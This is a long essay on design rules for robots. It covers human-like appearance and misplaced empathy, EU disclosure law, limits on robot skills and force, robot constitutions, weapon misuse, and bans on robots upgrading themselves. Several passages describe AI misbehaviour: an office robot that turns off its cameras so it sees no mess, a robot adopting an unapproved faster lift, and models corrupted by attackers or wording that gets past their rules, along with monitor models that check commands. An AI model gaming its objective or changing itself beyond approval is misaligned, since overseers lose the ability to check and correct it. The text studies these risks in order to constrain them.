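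Brooks arrives at a similar position for commercial reasons. He argues that people judge what a robot can do and how smart it is by its appearance, so the robot has to meet or slightly exceed the expectations its appearance creates. Making a robot look more impressive than it is may attract investors, but disappointed customers do not buy again or recommend it to others. The Roomba, the disc-shaped vacuum cleaner from Brooks's former company iRobot, creates accurate expectations, since its handle shows that a person can pick it up and nothing about it suggests that it can climb stairs or clean windows, which it can't.

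Brooks's law becomes less restrictive as robots improve. A humanoid that could do everything a human body can do would live up to its appearance, so the law would not rule out its shape. Misplaced empathy, though, is partly about what a robot can feel, and greater physical ability does not change that. The law is therefore a good reason to avoid giving today's clumsier machines humanoid bodies, but not a permanent one.

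### How much difference appearance makes

The case for a rule on appearance has three premises. The first is that a human-like form leads people to attribute more of a mind to a robot and to feel more concern for it. The second is that a machine-like form reduces both effects enough to matter. The third is that the resulting loss of usefulness and sales is acceptable.

Experiments directly support the link between appearance and concern. In *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008) showed participants humans mistreating robots, and found more empathy for the human-looking robots than for the mechanical-looking ones. The group got the same result in a web experiment with 120 people and four robots. Participants' general level of empathy did not predict how much empathy they expressed for the robots. If that is right, human-like design also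 affects people who are not especially empathetic.

The robot-abuse experiment by Yang and colleagues had a similar result. Viewers of the six-legged spider robot reported less anger (3.04 on average) than viewers of the two-legged robot (4.19) or the humanoid (4.12), even though the spider was treated worst, losing its legs. The other two scores are close, so the last steps towards a human appearance may add little to viewers' anger. That comparison is uncertain because the paper calls its most human-like robot a humanoid in one place and a four-legged, animal-like machine in another.

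In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), 1,163 people in the United States each read 13 pairs of descriptions of "artificial beings" and chose the one in each pair that it would be more wrong to harm. They were 15.9 percentage points more likely to choose a being with a human-like body than one with no body, and 6.6 points more likely to choose one with a robot-like body. Switching from a human-like to a robot-like body would therefore remove more than half of the body's effect. But a rule about bodies would not change the larger effect of expressing emotions. People were 22.1 points more likely to choose a being that expressed emotions "to a great extent" than one that expressed none.

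Participants chose between written descriptions, and people may behave differently towards a machine in front of them. It is also unclear whether a human-like body has its effect by suggesting a mind. The descriptions already covered signs of mind such as emotion and avoidance of damage, so Ladak and colleagues think people may simply favour whatever resembles them.

In *I saw it on YouTube!* (2020), Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel showed 160 people a video of the humanoid Atlas, the four-legged Spot or a Roomba. Their results indicate that unexpectedly human-like abilities may suggest a mind more strongly than appearance does, while appearance may attract more compassion and protection. If so, a plain casing would reduce people's compassion for a capable robot more than their belief that it thinks.

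A 2021 meta-analysis by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch, covering 78 studies and about 6,000 participants, found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall on how people perceived and responded to robots, but no positive effect on empathy. Riek's and Yang's results may differ because their participants saw robots in trouble, which gave them a reason to feel empathy, whereas an ordinary conversation with a robot may not. If so, appearance matters most when a robot seems to be suffering, which is also when a manufacturer could most easily exploit it.

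*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) cites evidence that people attribute more mental capacities to more human-like robots, though the relationship may not be linear. It also points out that many such studies simply ask people whether a robot has a mind. This is a measurement problem because someone who answers no may still treat the robot as if it had one.

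It is less clear whether a machine-like form reduces empathy enough to matter. In Yang's experiment, the type of robot accounted for only about 8% of the variation in reported anger. The rest came from differences between viewers and from other causes. Many people felt sorry even for the spider. "I did irrationally feel bad for it," one wrote, and others were also surprised at themselves. Yang and colleagues found this self-conscious empathy only among viewers of the spider. People may still feel sympathy for a robot with a mechanical body but find it easier to recognise the feeling as a mistake.

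Viewers of the spider mostly argued about property law, while some viewers of the most human-like robot wanted rights for it. One thought it should be able to defend itself against abuse. The EPSRC group had ruled out that ability, so misplaced empathy could lead to physical danger here.

There is a gap in the evidence on whether looking like a machine would reduce a robot's commercial leverage. The robot that begged Horstmann's participants not to switch it off was a small humanoid, and a fair comparison would have a plain cabinet make the same plea. Judging by the figures from Ladak and colleagues, the cabinet would probably have less influence than the humanoid but still a good deal, because it would also be expressing fear.

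All of this assumes that concern for the robot is misplaced. Ladak and colleagues cite the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's principle that designers should give AI systems features that evoke reactions appropriate to their real moral status. Under this principle, a robot without feelings should look like a machine, since otherwise people may waste resources on it. If engineers one day built a robot that could suffer, its appearance should make people care about it.

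### The uncanny valley

Manufacturers have their own reason not to make robots too human. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human. Liking then drops sharply, into what is called the uncanny valley, and recovers only once the likeness is nearly complete. *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa, 2026) reports that researchers therefore advise designers to aim for the "first peak", a stylised robot just before the drop. Other studies it cites found that too much human likeness can make consumers like a robot less, and that people may trust cartoon-like faces more than realistic ones.

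Honda and colleagues explain the valley by how well a robot fits the categories people already have. Suppose an observer sees something whose human likeness is y, and asks whether it is a robot or a human. Their measure of the observer's liking is

A(y) = p(robot | y) × ln p(y | robot) + p(human | y) × ln p(y | human).

Each logarithm measures how well a category explains what the observer sees. It falls with the square of the distance between y and a typical member of that category. The other terms are the probabilities the observer assigns to "robot" and "human" after looking. A plain robot fits the first category and a person fits the second, but a figure halfway between them surprises the observer either way, so the observer likes it less. An extended version of the model adds a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between how human the robot looks and how human its movements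 are.

In an experiment with images that blended a robot and a human, people rated robot-like appearances as more familiar after seeing a clear picture of a robot than after a blurred one. This gives manufacturers some reason to agree on a common look, because people might find a plain robot more appealing if they had a definite idea of what a robot looks like.

The first peak of the uncanny valley curve marks robots that people like, so a manufacturer that aims for it will produce something nobody could mistake for a person but many people will find adorable. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a 2025 review by Küster and colleagues, gives the example of hitchBOT, a "cute" hitchhiking robot that crossed Canada before vandals destroyed it in the United States in 2015. The review reports that thousands of people expressed sympathy, and that many apologised to the robot on Twitter. The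 uncanny valley therefore supports the rule that people should recognise a robot on sight, but it gives manufacturers no reason to avoid designs that people become attached to.

Eerie robots would not solve the problem either. Yang's viewers rated the two-legged robot the eeriest of the three but were no less angry on its behalf. The uncanny valley also may not last. Yang and colleagues cite research in which robots became less eerie with repeated exposure, and meta-analyses which suggest that people react badly to mismatched features rather than to near-human appearance itself. As designers correct the mismatches and the public gets used to humanoids, the commercial reason to keep robots looking like machines will weaken, and a written rule would become more necessary.

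### Do robots need human bodies?

The main objection to the rule is that a human shape is practical, because people have shaped homes, stairs, door handles and tools to fit human bodies. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, summarises the argument that a general-purpose robot will do best with hands, two legs and roughly human size and weight. It also gives the older view that a robot's shape should suit its job, with a squat disc on wheels for cleaning floors and a single fixed arm for building cars.

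A robot with wheels or tracks and an arm can do a surprising amount in spaces built for people. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, workers sent PackBots, which run on tracks, into the wrecked reactor buildings. Brooks reports that the robots opened doors by their handles under remote control, drove up staircases covered in rubble and pointed their cameras at pressure and temperature gauges. Sometimes a human shape would be a disadvantage. The Roomba robot vacuum is a low disc, so it can fit into the recess beneath kitchen cabinets and turn on the spot without bumping into anything new.

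These examples only partly answer the objection. People operated the PackBots remotely, and reading a gauge is much easier than cooking a meal with someone else's pans. The objection is strongest for a robot that is supposed to do everything a person does around the house, and much weaker for one with limited skills. The care robot has to bring tablets and pick up light objects from the floor, and a gripper on a wheeled cabinet is enough for that. Anyone who accepts limits on a robot's skills therefore has less reason to want a humanoid body.

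Even a robot that needs legs and hands does not need a face. Axelsson and Shevlin divide human-like design into three kinds, which copy how people look, how they behave, or how the body is structured, such as its joints and muscles. The need to climb stairs and use tools justifies only the structural kind. A face can show bystanders where the robot is about to go, but so can an arrow or a light. An inspector could check for human-like features one by one and ask what each is for, using a list similar to the one in ABOT, a research database of humanoid robots that already records whether a robot has a nose or eyelashes.

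One practical argument for human features is that they may protect robots from abuse. Yang and colleagues recommend them for robots in public places, where people might kick or vandalise a machine, because viewers were more protective of the robots that looked more human. Ladak and colleagues mention the same possible benefit, but cite research linking human likeness in AI with more abuse. A tougher casing seems safer than relying on vandals' sympathy, and it does not encourage other people to feel sorry for the machine.

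### Four hard cases

The versions of the rule give different answers for machines that are neither plain tools nor imitation people:

| Robot | Must not pass for a person | Recognisable on sight | No humanoid body without need | No displays of emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner with a name | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Four-legged robot | Complies | Complies | Complies | Depends on its sounds and movements |
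| Faceless robot with a warm voice | Could fail over the telephone | Complies | Complies | Fails if the voice expresses feelings |
| Patient simulator | Complies, because trainees know what it is | Fails if it is very lifelike | Complies, because the job needs a human body | Fails, because it has to show pain |

An owner who calls a vacuum cleaner Dusty is anthropomorphising a machine that has no human features. Axelsson and Shevlin would hold the owner mostly responsible for this, but the name does no harm. The manufacturer would break the rule if it sold the machine with eyes, or if the app sent a message that Dusty had missed its owner.

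Four-legged robots are a bigger problem, because a rule about human features does not apply to them. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of employees kicking the robot Spot to demonstrate its balance, and viewers were outraged. "It looked so dog-like. Poor Spot!" one wrote on Twitter. The outcry was so widespread that the animal-rights organisation PETA commented. It said that kicking a robot was far better than kicking a real dog, but that most reasonable people found even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

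The obvious remedy is to extend the rule to animal features that a robot does not need for its job. Spot could keep its legs, which let it cross rough ground, but a delivery robot would not need to whimper or wag a tail. Robot pets are harder to judge, because customers buy them for their resemblance to animals.

A faceless robot with a warm voice complies with every rule about bodies but may influence people more than a silent humanoid does. In the study by Ladak and colleagues, command of human language added 11.3 points to a being's chance of selection, on top of the larger effect of expressing emotion. Banning speech would be excessive, because the man with the care robot may not be able to read a small display. A clear, friendly voice can tell him that it is time for his tablets, but it need not sound hurt when he ignores it.

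How to prevent a robot from claiming feelings depends on how it talks. If it can only play recorded phrases, and none of them mentions feelings, it cannot say that it is lonely, which makes this a design limit. A robot that talks through a language model can be instructed never to claim feelings, but this is a conduct rule, and the model may break it. The mismatch that Honda and colleagues describe could lead manufacturers to make robots either less or more humanlike. If a human voice from a metal cabinet sounds odd, they can make the voice plainer or give the cabinet a face.

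Patient simulators are robots on which medical students practise before they treat real people. They need humanlike bodies to be useful, and a simulator that never showed pain would leave out part of what the students have to learn. The rule on humanoid bodies already allows exceptions where that form is needed, and a ban on displays of emotion would have to do the same. These exceptions carry little danger because the students know the simulator is a machine, leave it behind after the session, and are practising concern for future patients.

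An exception should depend on what the task requires, not on what customers prefer. Otherwise any manufacturer could claim one by saying that its buyers need a robot that smiles. A robot receptionist does not qualify, because people can check in at a screen. Even a robot that does qualify, such as a patient simulator, would need a clear label if the hospital displayed it at an open day, where visitors might not know what it was.

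### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine is cheaper than redesigning the machine. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

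Delays to other parts of the law have caused some confusion. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI. The only grace period under Article 50, which ended on 2 December 2026, applied to machine-readable marks on content from older AI systems and not to this duty.

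The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 20 July, apply the duty to humanoid robots and robotic pets, but not to industrial robots that work in closed settings away from people. Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that someone is dealing with a machine, while close imitation of a living thing or a human-sounding voice makes it less obvious.

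A lifelike robotic pet therefore needs a notice, while AI that only helps run a home appliance does not. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a dancing robot with visible mechanics as an example that needs no notice. The law thus gives makers a small incentive to design robots that look like machines, though avoiding a sentence of disclosure is unlikely to change many products.

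Providers cannot rely on the exception for obvious cases if the system's possible users include children, older people or others to whom its nature is less obvious. The maker of a talking care robot would be wise to include a notice even if the robot is a plain cabinet. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The robot must also disclose what it is when asked. The Commission expects that periodic reminders will probably be necessary where users may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions.

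Even so, Article 50(1) requires only the mildest version of the rule. A humanoid with silicone skin and a trembling voice can comply by saying at the start that it is an AI. This keeps people from mistaking it for a human, which is useful on the telephone, where callers cannot see what they are talking to. It does much less to prevent misplaced empathy, which people often feel even for robots they know are machines. The law also does not require the notice to include a statement that the robot has no feelings or an explanation of what it cannot do.

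Notices also become less effective with repetition. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message that appears too often, yet it also recommends reminders for the people most likely to forget. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice when a man with a failing memory talks to the same robot in his flat every day. If the robot is visibly a cabinet with a gripper, he can see what it is each time without remembering what it told him.

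## Restricting what a robot can do

Under the rule on skills, a robot must be unable to perform any task outside a short list. This is harder to achieve than listing its intended uses in a manual, and few robots meet the requirement. A cabinet on wheels with one gripper can do far less than a humanoid, which is an advantage under this rule.

### Hardware, task lists and instructions

A maker can restrict a robot through its hardware. The care robot's motors might be too weak to lift more than a kilogram, and its arm too short to reach the hob. The maker can also limit its software to routines for dispensing tablets, picking things up and sending readings, so that if the man asks for soup, the robot does nothing. A third option is to build a robot that can make soup and instruct it not to.

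Limiting a robot to weak motors or a fixed list of tasks is a design rule, because the limit still applies when the robot makes a mistake. An instruction to a capable robot is a conduct rule, which the robot has to understand and follow.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured how often AI models fail at this. They told the models a robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, showed them computer-generated pictures, and asked them to point to things the robot could safely handle. Across 164 tests, the models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The models made the most mistakes about grippers. In one test, the robot had only a simple clamp, which could not hold anything that would swing round in its grip. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grasp the object.

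Models have improved a great deal since then. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) collects Google DeepMind's own figures, according to which its latest planning model for robots followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time in July 2026, up from 47.2% for the version released that April. Even the newer model fails to follow about one instruction in fifty, whereas the limit set by a motor too weak to lift 20 kilograms holds every time.

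Hardware limits are crude, however. A weak arm can still drop a half-lifted saucepan or spill a cup of hot tea well within its weight limit. The limit caps the damage but does not prevent such accidents. A task list is more precise, but programmers make mistakes, and a software update can add new skills after the sale.

### Counting hazards

One reason to limit a robot's skills is that it leaves fewer combinations of skill, object and setting to test. In an invented example, a floor cleaner has three skills (driving, vacuuming and returning to its charger), meets 20 kinds of object and works in five kinds of room, which gives 3 × 20 × 5 = 300 combinations. A general household robot might have 200 skills, handle 500 kinds of object and work in 50 settings, from a wet bathroom to a child's birthday party, which gives 200 × 500 × 50 = 5 million. At one minute per test, the floor cleaner would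 need five hours of continuous testing and the household robot about nine and a half years.

Because the numbers multiply, modest restrictions help a lot. Halving the skills, the objects and the settings leaves an eighth of the combinations.

The figure of 5 million is too high in some respects, because it includes absurd combinations of skill and object that nobody needs to test. Engineers can also group similar cases, since a robot that handles one wine glass safely will probably handle another safely. But the figure leaves out sequences of skills, where an early step can make a later one dangerous, and counting these would raise the total. The floor cleaner can perform three skills in a row in 27 orders, and the household robot in 8 million. The figure also leaves out people, such as a toddler who grabs the robot's arm.

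The count also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. Swallowing an earring and handing a child a knife each count as one combination. A robot can also cause harm without using a skill. Brooks describes hospital robots that only carry dirty sheets and dishes, about as short a task list as a mobile robot can have. They can still block a corridor when nurses are rushing a critically ill patient to treatment.

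The numbers therefore don't estimate risk, but they show why the maker of a general robot can test only a sample and hope the rest turns out similarly, while the maker of a floor cleaner can test nearly everything.

Giving a robot fewer skills also reduces the ways it can be used to cause harm. A thief who takes over a floor cleaner, for example, cannot make it open the front door. Owners also have more accurate expectations of a robot with few skills. Someone who knows that a machine only vacuums will not leave it to watch a baby. It is much harder to guess the limits of a robot that cooks, chats and folds laundry, and easier to trust it too far.

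### The office-cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show how a machine with a harmless job could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. If told to clean until it can see no mess, it might turn off its cameras. It might ask people every few minutes what it may throw away, or else incinerate somebody's phone. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office.

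One remedy they considered was to have the robot leave things as people would wish to find them, with the rubbish gone, the chairs under the desks and the vases upright. Peter Hankins, who discussed the paper on the blog Conscious Entities, replied that such a robot would also clear away papers that somebody wanted left out. To know what people want in every case, it would need something like human understanding. Hankins thought that in practice we could avoid these problems without much difficulty by giving the robot a more limited and stereotyped job, and not expecting it to move from one job to another without adjustment.

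This works for most of the examples. A robot that follows a set route for forty minutes gains nothing by closing its eyes. If it collects rubbish in a bin that a person empties, the phone isn't destroyed, and if it doesn't mop, the outlet is safe. The vase is still at risk, because even a small vacuum cleaner can bump into a wobbly table. The narrower job also leaves more work for people, who have to lift the chairs and check the bin for phones. When Hankins wrote, no robot could have understood an office anyway, so narrowing the job sacrificed less usefulness than it does now.

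### Force and speed limits near people

Factories already restrict robots by design. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers mechanical stops that block an arm's movement and software that limits it. It also covers several ways for a robot to work close to people. A worker can guide the arm by hand, the robot can monitor its distance from people and slow down or stop as they approach, or it can limit its power and force in case it touches someone.

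The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. According to the safety-equipment maker IDEC, the class depends on a robot's mass, maximum force and maximum speed, and the required level of safety depends on the risk. Manufacturers can therefore benefit from building lighter, weaker and slower robots.

The companion standard for complete robot installations requires a reduced-speed function. The machine-safety company IBF Solutions gives the upper limit for this speed as 250 millimetres per second, about a fifth of walking pace. Low speed matters because a moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy at that limit, but 5 joules, sixteen times as much, at one metre per second.

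The limit on how hard a robot may press on a person depends on the part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, limits the force to 140 newtons on a hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. ISO has since moved most of the specification's requirements into its main standards.

A speed limit in software can count as a design rule because the standards also specify how reliable it must be. The reduced-speed function must reach "performance level d" or its equivalent, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. An instruction to a language model has no comparable guarantee.

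ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because collaboration depends on the application, not just the robot. For example, an arm that moves gently can still injure someone if it holds a knife. ISO's industrial standard also assumes a workplace closed to the public, where everyone present is a working adult. ISO expressly excludes healthcare robots and household products from it, so it does not cover the older man's care robot. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482. In any case, limits suited to a healthy factory worker might be too high for someone with brittle bones.

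### General-purpose robot models

Robot developers are now trying to build machines with as many skills as possible. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of AI models meant to control many kinds of robot. One model turns camera images and ordinary language into movement, and another, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps of a task and checks progress. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the company's head of robotics, Parada (2026), describes a demonstration by the humanoid Apollo 2. Asked to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the right place.

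The robots' reliability depends heavily on the task. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the system unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but tied a rubbish bag only 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40%. Utomo adds that the system screwed a bulb in on 36% of attempts. It picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7%. A robot with a plain two-fingered gripper succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertion tasks, so a simple hand may be the better choice where the job allows it.

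The care robot has to pick things up from the floor, and a machine that fails more than half the time would be a nuisance. Brooks estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time at low cost, and another ten years for each additional nine. This timetable reflects decades of slower progress, and a safety score that doubled between April and July suggests that the next decade may be quicker.

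In its official description of the planning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind currently tells users not to use the model in healthcare, transport or other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury.

Makers have good reasons to prefer one adaptable machine, including that they can spread the cost of developing a model over many products. Parada reports that a model small enough to run on the robot itself can learn to control a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The model remains limited on tasks unlike those in its training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Customers would also rather buy and store one household robot than separate machines for floors, dishes and laundry.

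The best argument for general models is that even a narrow job contains surprises. If somebody moves the bin, a fixed routine for emptying it fails, whereas a robot with a general model can look for it. This is a reason to let a robot recognise many things, but not to let it do many things. A tablet dispenser is safer if it can tell a visiting grandchild from its owner, provided that it can use this knowledge only to keep the drawer shut.

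Parada also accepts that versatility makes safety harder. In Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, Parada calls the safety question "even more pressing" because robots will be in many more situations. The household example also involves a growing number of settings.

A maker could combine the two approaches by putting a general model behind a short task list. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that the planning model acts by calling "tools" that a developer has declared, such as a navigation program. If a developer declared only tools for driving, vacuuming and docking, the planner could do nothing else. But the model that turns ordinary language into movement can also be declared as a tool, and a list containing only that tool would still allow almost everything the robot's body can do.

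The company's newest safety test, ASIMOV-Agentic, checks whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when it is unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, argues that this does not establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. A short list of permitted tasks, written for the site and kept outside the model's control, would define that.

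### Robot constitutions

If a robot keeps its full range of abilities, its maker has to rely on written rules for how it uses them. Google DeepMind calls a set of such rules a constitution. Sermanet and colleagues reported 84.3% agreement with people's judgements for the best constitution, averaged over two conditions. In one, the model judged instructions normally. In the other, the researchers told it that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still keep strictly to its constitution, to imitate a model that has gone wrong or that an attacker has corrupted.

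| Rules given to the model | Normal | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Under normal conditions, the best constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and Asimov's laws by one and a half, as the model's own judgement was already nearly as good. Written rules made a large difference only when the model's values were reversed. The comparison also somewhat favours written rules, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. A real attacker would also be unlikely to remind the model to obey its constitution.

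Specific rules seem to work better than general ones. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply without any concept of good or harm. Such a rule is nearly a design rule, because a solid fence would do the same job without a model. But specific rules make a constitution longer. The best one runs to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, which makes it slow for a robot to process and hard for people to check. The version with 32 rules is 24 times shorter and scored only two points lower.

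Adding exceptions to a robot's rules does not always improve them. After a model added exceptions to Asimov's laws over ten rounds, average agreement fell from 75.1% to 67.7%. Rules can also make a robot too cautious. In a live demonstration, one model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

A separate model that checks the robot's commands gives more protection. The team took seven staged attacks on a self-driving robot, assumed that the attacker had already corrupted the main model, and had a second model judge whether each resulting command was acceptable. With some constitutions, the second model caught every dangerous command. But seven situations are very few, and the second model had trustworthy camera images. Without them, no constitution would help it catch the team's example of a robot that agrees to deliver a cake when the parcel on its back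 is a bomb.

### Weapons and other misuse

A short task list would not stop the bomb either, because a delivery robot is meant to deliver parcels. Boden and colleagues conceded that an inventive owner could probably use any robot for violence. Restricting a robot's skills cannot make misuse impossible, but it can make misuse more difficult and reduce how much harm the robot can do.

How much harm a misused robot can do depends largely on its strength, its speed and the load it can carry. A four-legged robot built to take heavy sensors over rough ground can carry a rifle, unlike a floor cleaner. How hard a robot is to misuse depends on how it takes instructions. Turning a single-purpose machine into a weapon requires tools and some skill, but if a general household robot already handles knives, an attacker may need only wording that gets past its rules. Limiting a robot's physical abilities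 does least to prevent misuse that needs no force, such as spying, because a weak robot can carry a camera as well as a strong one.

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, the Chinese company Unitree and four other firms pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their own advanced mobile general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They did not object to technology that states already used to defend themselves.

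The pledge covered only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics did not sign, and its four-legged robot had appeared with a rifle on its back at an American army trade show in 2021. In 2024 the American company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower. That year, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle during a joint exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought the machine looked like one of Unitree's, but Unitree denied selling to the military. If both the observers and Unitree were right, an army could obtain and arm a signatory's product without the company's help.

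The pledge concerns what companies do and whom they sell to, apart from a promise to explore technical features. It left the robots just as strong and just as easy to attach things to. A design rule would have to change the machine itself, for example by lowering the load it can carry or by making it stop when it detects equipment the maker has not approved. An army could probably remove the detector, and would find it harder to strengthen the legs of a robot built to carry less.

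Payload limits make outdoor robots less useful, because a payload too small for a rifle is also too small for many of the instruments that inspection companies want to mount. Boden and colleagues accepted that even their milder rule, against designing robots as weapons, would limit what companies could sell. Payload limits usually matter less in a home, since tablets and dropped spectacles weigh very little. A robot that helps someone up after a fall is harder to restrict. It needs enough strength to lift an adult, which is also enough to hurt one, so its maker has to limit the tasks it uses that strength for and how fast it moves during them.

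## Preventing robots from upgrading themselves

A speed limit on a robot that lifts people protects them only if the robot cannot later change the limit. The ban on self-upgrading keeps such limits in force after the sale. Without the ban, a robot sold with few skills could acquire many more within a year. The ban still allows many changes, because it applies only to those that no responsible person has approved.

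### Five kinds of change after sale

A robot that lifts patients from bed to wheelchair in a care home can change in several ways. Its maker may issue a repair, such as a fix for software that misreads the weight sensor. The care home may install a new skill, such as turning patients over in bed. The robot may adjust itself within fixed bounds, for example by mapping a bedroom. It may learn from its own lifts and start to move patients differently. It may also rewrite its own software or fit itself with a stronger hand.

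| Change | Who decides on it | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair issued by the maker | The maker | No |
| New skill installed by the owner | The owner | No, though it may break the rule on skills |
| Adjustment within fixed bounds | The robot, within limits the maker has tested | No |
| Learning that alters behaviour | The robot | Yes, until a responsible person approves the result |
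| Rewriting software or adding hardware | The robot | Yes, until a responsible person approves the result |

It can be hard to tell adjustment from learning. A practical test is whether testers could check the whole range of possible results before the robot is sold. If the robot may choose any lifting speed between five and ten centimetres per second, they can try both ends of the range and a few speeds in between. They cannot do this for a neural network that keeps altering millions of internal numbers. Mapping passes the test as long as a bad map can't cause an accident. For example, a robot whose map shows a staircase as floor must still stop at the top step, using a separate sensor that detects the drop.

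Robots that run on language models can change their behaviour by keeping notes, even though their program stays the same. Some notes are harmless, such as one saying that a patient likes the curtains open. But a note to pull harder when a strap sticks is a new rule about force, so the ban on self-upgrading should cover it.

Language models can also write programs, so a robot could plausibly use one to write itself a new gripping routine overnight. Robots change their own hardware less often. Some factory arms swap tools from a rack, but this is not an upgrade because a person has already approved the tools.

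### A faster way to lift a patient

The argument for the ban is that a safety assessment covers only the machine that was tested. If the robot later changes itself, the assessment may no longer apply, and no identifiable person would be responsible for the result.

Suppose testers approved a 40-second lift in which the robot raises the patient straight up, moves across and lowers the patient into the chair. After some months, the robot finds that it can finish in 25 seconds by starting to swing the patient sideways before they are clear of the mattress.

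The old assessment covers the new lift if the testers tried every path the arms can take at every permitted speed, but not if they tried only the 40-second movement. Testing every path and speed is possible for a simple machine, although the number of tests grows quickly with each joint and each type of patient.

The new lift could also be dangerous while staying within all the robot's fixed limits. The arms move no faster and press no harder than before, but nobody thought to forbid sliding the patient sideways across the mattress, which can damage an old person's skin. The robot would not detect the injury, because it measures only time and falls, and the sore appears days later.

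The robot's own record cannot easily replace the missing tests. If the true risk of injury were 1.5% per lift, the robot would still have a (1 − 0.015)^200, or about 5%, chance of completing 200 of the faster lifts without an injury. By the usual statistical standard, a record of 200 safe lifts therefore cannot rule out a risk of one injury in 67 lifts. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 lifts without an injury, or more than 16 years at five lifts a day.

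The claim that nobody is responsible for the result is the weakest part of the argument. Under the EPSRC principles some human is always responsible, and here the obvious candidate is the maker, who chose to sell a robot that learns. The maker might reply that the care home let the robot practise on unusual patients, and the care home might say it never asked for a faster lift, but a court could still divide the blame between them. It is more accurate to say that nobody decided on the new lift, so nobody examined it before the robot used it on a patient.

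### What robots learn after sale

Most robots on sale in 2025 and 2026 seem to learn little without human help. Vacuum cleaners map rooms, but they adjust only within fixed bounds. Google DeepMind's small model that runs on the robot itself needs examples from people before it can control a new robot.

Robots improve with experience when their makers retrain them. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described a method in which robots practise jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry, people correct some of their mistakes, and the company retrains the model on the results. On some of the hardest tasks this more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved their failure rate. The retraining took place separately from the robots' work, so a company can test each new version before installing it.

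Learning shared across a fleet can work in the same way. Tesla collects recordings from customers' cars, trains its driving software centrally and sends new versions to the cars. A maker of lifting robots could do this too, and a thousand robots doing five lifts a day would give it evidence from 30,000 lifts in six days.

They would also spread a mistake just as fast. If the 25-second lift injured one patient in a hundred, a single robot would injure somebody about every 20 days, but a thousand robots that adopted it at once would injure 50 people a day. The maker can limit the harm by testing the new lift on dummies and then releasing it to a few robots first. If the robots pass what they learn directly to each other, nobody has the chance to do either, so the ban matters more for a fleet than for a single robot.

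### Self-evolving machines in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes close in places to banning self-upgrading. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The maker must also prevent any machine, even while it is learning, from changing its settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous. Logs must show which versions of the safety software were installed over the past five years.

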